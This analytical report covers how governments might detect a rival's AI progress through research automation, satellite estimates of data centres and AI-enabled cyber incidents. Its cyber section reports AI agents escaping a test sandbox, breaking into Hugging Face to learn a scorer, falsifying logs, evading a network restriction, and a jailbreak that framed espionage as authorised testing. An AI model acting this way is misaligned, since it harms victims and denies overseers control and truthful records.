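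Efficiency gains are harder to attribute to automation. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability normally falls fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei estimated in 2025, a sixteenfold fall in one year would amount to two years of progress. If the laboratory's staff had not grown, AI might have done the extra work, but the laboratory might also have bought better chips, trained its model on a competitor's outputs, or had one very good idea. A few talented people can have such an idea without AI, so staff numbers are a poor guide to how many discoveries to expect. The laboratory can also hide the gain by not publishing its costs, or by keeping its prices high and taking a larger profit.

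### People and private messages

A well-placed employee could provide better evidence than all of these external signs by reporting who chooses the experiments, whether AI systems run them without help, and how good the unreleased models are. Ordinary details might be useful too. At OpenAI, for example, fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical help on one of the company's main support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. Outsiders wouldn't see these changes, but an employee might mention them to a friend.

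METR's study suggests that even very successful espionage would leave much doubt. Its researchers had permission to examine private data and question employees for 11 weeks, but they could only narrow the speedup to between 1.3 and 3. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

Some inside information is also misleading, even when nobody intends to deceive. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them with little thought and partly because making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An intelligence service that intercepted the polls without that warning might report a speedup six times as large as METR's estimate.

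A laboratory could also plant such messages, or let each team see only its own part of the work. Arnold expects a state might spread false information to understate its progress. He also thinks American agencies would find Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate than Chinese agencies find American ones, because Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Automation could make infiltration harder still by reducing the number of employees who know enough to be useful sources. But AI agents leave written records of what they do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a hacker who reached the logs might learn more than any employee could remember.

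### Combining the signs

In the earlier example, the ten weak signals were independent, but real signs may share an innocent cause. Suppose a government is watching a secretive foreign laboratory. It starts by assigning a 10% chance that the laboratory has automated its research, a 30% chance that the laboratory is carrying out a large conventional training run, and a 60% chance that nothing unusual is happening. Its analysts then observe five signs. The table gives an invented probability of seeing each sign under each of these explanations.

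| Sign | Automated research | Large training run | Nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get less computing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Electricity use rises without new products | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Researchers publish less | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The laboratory hires fewer junior researchers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A source reports that AI does most of the research | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first two signs tend to occur together whenever there is a large training run, so neither helps to distinguish automated research from that run. It is therefore a mistake to compare automation with all other explanations combined and multiply the likelihood ratios for the five signs. Doing so treats the first two signs as independent evidence and gives a product of about 34, which raises the probability of automation from 0.10 to 0.79.

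The correct calculation multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the five numbers in its column. This gives 0.00756 for automated research, 0.00567 for a training run and 0.00022 for nothing unusual. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02. The government can be almost sure that something unusual is happening but still be unsure whether it is automated research or a training run.

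The source's report is the only one of the five signs that bears directly on who is doing the research, but it is also one of the easiest to fake. If the source was only repeating office gossip, the probability of automation falls to 0.37 and a conventional training run becomes the more likely explanation.

Automation doesn't guarantee a decisive advantage either. If the government thinks the rival has an even chance of gaining one with automation and almost no chance without it, then p, the overall chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, is about 0.28. That is below the 0.4 at which a strike became worthwhile in the earlier example.

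The government could wait to see whether the chips go back to serving customers, which would help separate the two main explanations. The chips can go back when a training run ends, but automated research has no natural end. Suppose the chips have still not returned after six months, and that the chance of this is 0.8 under automation and 0.2 under either alternative. The probability of automation then rises to 0.84 and p to about 0.42, just above the threshold.

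By then a strike might remove less of the danger. If the laboratory had copied its work to other sites during the six months, lowering s (the share of the danger that a strike removes) from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold would have risen to 0.5. The government would then have a weaker case for attacking, despite its better evidence. The example also treats automation as something a laboratory either has or lacks, though Anthropic's figures rose from 1% to 26% over five months. Two analysts could therefore agree on every number in the table but mean different things by "automated".

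### Can automated research be a trigger?

Automated research is stronger evidence of future power than a product launch or a benchmark record, because it affects how quickly a rival could improve everything else. It is also harder to observe. Outsiders can see chips, buildings and finished products, but not whether a person or an AI chose the next experiment. Once they know about the activity, they can fairly easily identify who is responsible, since a laboratory has an owner and an address, though a government may not know whether a company is working for itself or for the state.

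The share of work that Claude led rose by one or two percentage points in some months and by nine in another, but none of those months stands out as the start of automated research. Disclosures are easier to date. METR's report came out on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within five days. Three months earlier, even the project's most bullish author had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance. Anthropic had already published speedup estimates of at least 1.5 times in September and then 1.7 times, so the report's independence and the attention it received probably mattered as well as its new evidence. A defector or a leaked document could similarly lead a government to revise its view of a rival within days.

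Such disclosures may become more frequent. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly and to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Regular publication could make each new figure less alarming, or it could give a rival convenient dates on which to act. A rival could trust the figures only as far as it trusted the evaluators, and it would learn nothing from them about laboratories that had refused to take part.

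Whether a rival would still have time to act depends on how much automation speeds up research and whether each advance speeds up the next. If research went only twice as fast, the three-month delay considered earlier would give the laboratory six months of progress instead of 30, which is serious but leaves time for sanctions, espionage or negotiation. If each advance sped up the next, every additional three months the government spent waiting for proof would give the laboratory more progress than the last. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher provides much earlier warning, but it is only a company's goal, and a rival that treated the date as certain might prepare to act against a system that did not exist.

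## Data centres seen from space and struck in war

The buildings that hold a laboratory's chips are much easier to observe than its research. The largest AI data centres can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average, and most take more than a year to build. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate their computing power. An enemy can also find and attack data centres, as Iran did in March 2026 when it damaged three of Amazon's in the Gulf.

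### How analysts measure a site from outside

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Cooling units appear as boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators usually stand in a row beside the building. A substation normally stands nearby, connecting the site to the electricity grid.

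Documents can provide details that the images don't show. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the paperwork lists the number of generators and the power of each. Their combined power roughly indicates the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run fully. Power requests are also useful. Cleanview cites a May 2025 document from a Memphis utility showing that Elon Musk's company xAI was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) at its first Colossus site and had asked for another 150. Epoch AI sometimes also uses thermal images from drones to help determine whether a site has started operating.

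The main calculation relies on heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

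IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies the power of one chip by about 1.74, to cover the memory, networking and other equipment each chip needs, and then divides IT power by the result.

### From cooling units to chips at Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, owns its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's growth from February 2025, when workers began clearing land. By September 2025, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. The company then added more chillers and large arrays of fans. By mid-June 2026, Epoch AI thought the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power.

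The table continues the calculation from that figure. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at up to 1.2 kilowatts and the newer B300 at up to 1.4. Each has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.

| Step | Calculation | Estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling to IT power | Count and measure the cooling units | 850 MW | 610 to 1,190 MW |
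| IT power to chips, if all are B200s | 850 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) | 407,000 | 290,000 to 570,000 |
| IT power to chips, if all are B300s | 850 MW ÷ (1.4 kW × 1.74) | 349,000 | 250,000 to 490,000 |
| Chips to H100 equivalents | Number of chips × 2.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.4 million |

The ranges reflect Epoch AI's finding that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors are possible because a cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. That is encouraging, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data.

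Epoch AI based its published figure for the site, 946 MW, on better evidence than the cooling equipment. SpaceX listed about 440,000 chips in three batches in a stock-market filing. Their servers would use about 830 MW, and Epoch AI added 14% for other computing equipment. If the filing is accurate, an analyst who had only the satellite images would have underestimated the power by about 10% and the number of chips by between 7% and 21%. Epoch AI still needed the images, because SpaceX described half of the chips as its next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI used the new cooling and power equipment to judge that the expansion had happened. An analyst studying a secret site would have no such filing and would have to rely on much wider ranges.

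Satellite images are useful for exposing large exaggerations. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt (1,000 MW), but Epoch AI could see only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The images are less useful for comparing sites of similar size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic use, ahead of Colossus 2 in November, with 1,037 MW, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

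Analysts can also misread satellite images. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It noticed the error because the figure was implausible for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. Two governments using the same images might therefore reach different estimates.

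### Chinese sites

Chinese data centres are harder to assess, partly because permits are less available and because builders often enclose substations, which makes them harder to spot. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are American.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the better-documented Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Analysts judged when each building began operating by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured streaks on the cooling fans. The streaks appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. A notice from the local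 government helped the analysts estimate when another building would open. They had to guess how full the buildings were, and assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre uses, and a wrong assumption about them can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than any error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site with 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger, but the equivalent of only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's weaker H20 chip there. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Zhangbei had the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would estimate the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s, more than six times as many.

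It may also be unclear who owns the chips. The company VNET runs a 221 MW campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both chip owner and user, but marks both entries as speculative. The opening dates are also partly based on the analysts' assumption that fitting out each building takes three months after its structure is complete.

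Much larger Chinese sites may exist. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched part of it on. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites unnamed people who say DeepSeek also plans a site of roughly a gigawatt at Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. If Z.ai's site is as large as reported, it has almost six times Horinger's power capacity, and one good satellite image could considerably change public understanding of Chinese computing.

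### What construction can warn of

Data centres usually take long enough to build that rivals have ample warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus 2 was faster, probably because the company started with an existing building. Its first 239 MW were in operation less than eight months after land clearing began. Even eight months would give a rival time to investigate, negotiate or prepare an attack.

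A government would find it hard to decide which stage of a data centre's growth to respond to. Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027. A government could set a red line at a round number such as a gigawatt, but New Carlisle appears to have crossed that line in autumn 2026, and the margin of error is too wide to rule out that Colossus 2 crossed it first. A red line at the size of the largest site yet built would be no better, because the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

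Forecasts of when a data centre will be finished can also be wrong by months. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that it did so between April and June. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. A rival that had timed an ultimatum to either site's expected completion would have issued it too early.

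A new building also does not show whether its chips are training models, serving customers or standing idle, or even which company is using them. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI shares the chips with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic began using the site in June 2026 under a contract with a competitor, so a government that monitored only Anthropic's own construction projects would have missed the added capacity.

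Suppose a rival seeking a decisive advantage would build a gigawatt site with probability 0.95, and a rival interested only in commercial AI would do so with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.36. A government that saw the site would raise its estimate that the rival is seeking a decisive advantage from 0.10 to just 0.13, even though the site might cost $30 billion.

### Computing power as a proxy for capability

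Some proposals for red lines rely on computing power because outsiders can estimate it, but more computing power doesn't always produce a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run brought larger gains than expanding the main run. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, since OpenAI would soon have larger data centres and could expand both kinds of training.

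Efficiency gains also let a smaller site match what a larger one could do earlier. If better methods alone cut the computing needed for a given result fourfold a year, Horinger could match the present performance of Colossus 2 in just under two years. Dario Amodei's fourfold estimate seems to include better hardware as well, so Horinger would probably need longer. Colossus 2 would also benefit from better methods in the meantime. Computing power is therefore a reasonable guide to which country will probably lead over several years, but a poor guide to the month when a laboratory will make a breakthrough.

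A training run can also be larger than any single site could support. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI said it had done the same with GPT-4.5. This requires fast connections between the sites and careful engineering to keep the chips from sitting idle. But a developer that can meet these requirements can avoid building the single enormous facility that an analyst would be watching for.

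### Hiding a data centre

Spreading chips over many sites may be the easiest way to hide them. Epoch AI usually includes an American data centre only if it will eventually reach about 100 MW. Ten sites of 90 MW would together have nearly as much power as Colossus 2, and each would look like an ordinary commercial project. A building's design can also conceal its capacity. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

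A developer can also build underground. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. An underground site still needs electricity and has to release its heat, but the power and cooling equipment doesn't have to be next to the chips. The turbines that supply Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at the building in Memphis would miss them.

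A gigawatt data centre is probably easier to hide in a country with a very large grid, where it would be a smaller share of total demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of demand would equal about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, and that China and the United States could accommodate it more easily. Those are also the two countries most likely to want a secret site.

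Owners could also build decoys. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking, so a complete but empty site would cost about a third of the full price. Sheds with imitation fans would cost far less and might pass for a data centre in a low-resolution image, but the owner would have to heat them to deceive a thermal camera. A state that expected an attack might accept the expense, because missiles that hit decoys could not be used against the real data centre.

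### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment, and that water from the firefighting did further damage in some cases.

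AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power failure in one should not stop the others. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Storage, databases and general computing failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages across the region. The article cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

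Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had fully restored three services by 3 March, within days of the strikes, while more than a dozen remained disrupted. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026) describes another strike on 1 April, after which Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline.

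On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company as saying the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time and so recovered much faster than the data centres did.

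Iran justified the attacks by pointing to how the data centres were already being used. The Fars news agency, which is close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence activities. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. It is unclear whether any of that work took place in the buildings Iran hit.

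Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not acting to prevent AGI. It attacked general cloud services rather than a project that might one day give someone a decisive advantage. A threat in April came somewhat closer to preventive action. Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. But Iran threatened the site as American-linked infrastructure and made no reported claim about superintelligence.

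### What the strikes showed about data centres as targets

A few drones disabled buildings designed to cope with ordinary accidents. A data centre needs working power, cooling and networks at the same time, so an attacker can stop it without destroying every chip. This supports MAIM's premise that large data centres are vulnerable to physical attack. But the sites hit were within easy range of Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on Memphis or Inner Mongolia would be far harder to carry out and could lead to nuclear war.

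AWS customers who had no copy of their data elsewhere lost it permanently, but an AI developer could keep spare copies of its weights. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive. A strike would mainly take away computing power, and the developer might be able to rent replacements, as Anthropic did at Colossus 2. It would do more harm if one site held most of the computing power the project could use.

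The UAE is reportedly planning to make its data centres harder to attack. Its planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi was to have five gigawatts of capacity on a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites people familiar with the plans, who say the campus will likely be replaced by a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. If dispersal halved what a strike could achieve, the threshold for p in the earlier model would double from 0.4 to 0.8.

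Hendrycks and colleagues feared that shielding a data centre would alarm rivals, but since March 2026 Iran's strikes in the Gulf have given countries an obvious defensive reason to do it. The strikes may therefore have made an underground data centre less suspicious, at least to a government that takes the change into account. Suppose that a government sees a 10% chance that a rival is seeking dominance, and that a state seeking dominance would build a protected site with a probability of 30%. If other states would have built one with a probability of 3% before the strikes, finding such a site would have raised the government's estimate from 10% to 53%. If the strikes have increased that 3% to 15%, the same discovery now raises the estimate only to 18%.

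### The five tests

A giant data centre is easy to see, and outsiders can usually identify the country and company building it, even if they don't know who will use the chips. It also leaves rivals more time to act than a finished model does. However, it is weaker evidence of how powerful the builder will become. The builder also doesn't become much stronger on any one day of construction, even when an event has a clear date, such as the official ceremony that accompanied land clearing at Horinger in October 2023.

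The discovery of a hidden site could be a more effective trigger. It would happen on a particular date, and if a government published the pictures, other countries would have to respond to the same evidence at the same time. The builder would also have to explain why it had kept the site secret. But a state that hid one site might well have hidden others, and missiles might not reach chips inside a mountain. The government that discovered the site could therefore have a stronger reason to attack, even though an attack might be less likely to work.

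## AI-enabled cyberattacks and escaped agents

A cyberattack has a clearer beginning than the construction of a data centre, and it can do harm the same day. Several dramatic cyber incidents involving AI came to light between November 2025 and November 2026. Some were attacks by hackers using AI, while others involved AI agents breaking into real systems that nobody had told them to enter. They are a rough natural test of whether such a shock leads a state to attack a rival's AI programme.

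### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got Claude to take part by presenting the work as authorised security testing, and by Anthropic's estimate Claude carried out 80 to 90% of it. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made the operators' job harder by giving them supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

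Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and published its findings on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the campaign. The Chinese government denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to check its account. The most visible response in Washington was the House Homeland Security Committee's request that Dario Amodei testify.

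The hackers had used an American model. Anthropic could cut off their access by closing their accounts, but destroying every AI laboratory in China would not have stopped them from using it.

### Models that can attack networks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to several dozen organisations so they could fix their own systems first. METR was already testing an early version in March, so the model had existed for weeks before foreign governments could read about it.

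The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against an alert security team.

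Mythos Preview acted as a trigger without having attacked anyone, though the decision it prompted was only about whether the United States and China should talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm over the model led American and Chinese officials to consider reviving talks on an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue those talks but found little interest. He said this had changed within weeks.

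OpenAI reached a similar point in September. Its safety rules rate a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. A published rating is about the closest AI has come to an official threshold with a date, but more than three weeks passed between the warning and the confirmation, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

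### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they also tried to cover their tracks by falsifying logs.

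Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, an investigator could reasonably have suspected a foreign state, since hundreds of coordinated intruders look more like a national hacking unit than a test that went wrong. The victim was a private company in the same country as the developer, so a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing but probably not dangerous. The consequences could have been much worse if the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry.

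### Agents in government systems

According to VOA, Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed in late September, weeks or months after the fact, that its agents had also probed American government websites for a way in over the summer, though such probes do not always succeed.

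Australia and the United States are allies, and OpenAI is subject to American law. Both governments could demand explanations from the company, take it to court or change their own security. Neither had any reason to treat the intrusions as the act of an enemy.

### The ARTEX campaign

The attacks of autumn 2026 were closer to what a theory of triggers requires, because investigators suspected a rival state. On 21 October Microsoft blamed a Chinese government-aligned group, which it calls Storm-0940, for a campaign against hundreds of organisations around the world. One victim was ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that since September the group had broken into organisations in government, defence, energy and several other sectors. The group used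 ARTEX, a publicly available tool in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a network.

AI mainly made familiar methods faster. In some cases the hackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) adds that they tried to enter the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. Most attempts failed, and Microsoft cautioned that a successful login did not prove the hackers had taken any data. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

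The European Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October, the day after Microsoft's announcement, and took several applications offline as a precaution. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026), citing Politico, reports that these included a system staff use for payslips. The attack did not become public until Politico broke the story four weeks later. On 19 November, a spokesman then confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" but refused to discuss who was behind it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that investigators had so far found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole. On 23 November, Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that China was suspected.

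### Establishing who was responsible

How quickly investigators can identify an attacker depends partly on who runs the AI. GTG-1002 worked through accounts at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so each company had better records than any outside investigator could get. A group that runs a public tool on its own machines leaves no such records with a developer. According to Help Net Security, the original copy of ARTEX disappeared from the internet in October after complaints of misuse, but other copies are still available.

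| Incident | First known activity | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025, by Anthropic, to a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | After OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
| American government websites | Summer 2026 | Late September 2026, by OpenAI, to its own agents |
| ARTEX campaign | September 2026 | 21 October 2026, by Microsoft, to a Chinese government-aligned group |
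| European Commission | 22 October 2026 | None by the Commission; press reports on 23 November of suspected Chinese backing |

A shared tool also makes an attack harder to attribute. Suppose investigators initially see a 50% chance that a particular state's hackers carried out an attack, and those hackers would use a certain tool 60% of the time. If the tool is private and other attackers would use it 5% of the time, finding it raises the chance that the state was responsible to 92%. If the tool is public and other attackers would use it 40% of the time, finding it raises the chance only to 60%. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI and CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity emergency team, had both seen several different groups using ARTEX, so its situation is closer to the public case. An attacker could also choose a tool to throw suspicion on someone else.

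Even a correct attribution may leave the state's role unclear. Microsoft described Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese government, which could mean that the group was following government orders or only that it hoped to sell to the government. Knowing which group used ARTEX also doesn't reveal whose AI it used, because the tool can work with different companies' language models.

### What companies and governments did

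The companies themselves took some of the strongest measures. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The Associated Press linked this pause to the earlier probing of American government sites.

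Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the New York City Council heard from AI companies and former employees on 5 October. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

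On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to announce a process for keeping their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This promise addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face, but the accord is not legally binding.

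### The US–China incident channel

Plans for an emergency line between Washington and Beijing predate all of these incidents. The Los Angeles Times traces them to a 2023 meeting between the two governments in California. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and moved the conversation to American export controls. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

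On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not include chip controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The White House announced an agreement on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text promised a channel for "SI incidents" (short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term), while the Chinese text called them "AI incidents". Neither text defined an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify what information each side would share.

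Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the next summit, in Shenzhen, to advance the wider dialogue. After the summit, he instead announced an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit included this understanding. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

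Officials still have to decide when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an agent getting into websites in either country without permission. He thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents had reached Chinese systems in 2026, Washington would have had several reasons to call Beijing under Triolo's standard, but possibly none under Chan's.

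If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, a call from Washington might not settle the matter, because Washington would say it was an accident even if the attack were deliberate. China would need evidence, perhaps the developer's records, which a company such as OpenAI might not want to give to a foreign government. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that an outside investigator could provide the evidence, though Beijing would have to accept the investigator.

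### Why no state attacked a rival's AI programme

No state publicly responded to these incidents with preventive action against a rival's AI programme, such as an ultimatum, air strike or acknowledged cyberattack, though some may have used secret sabotage.

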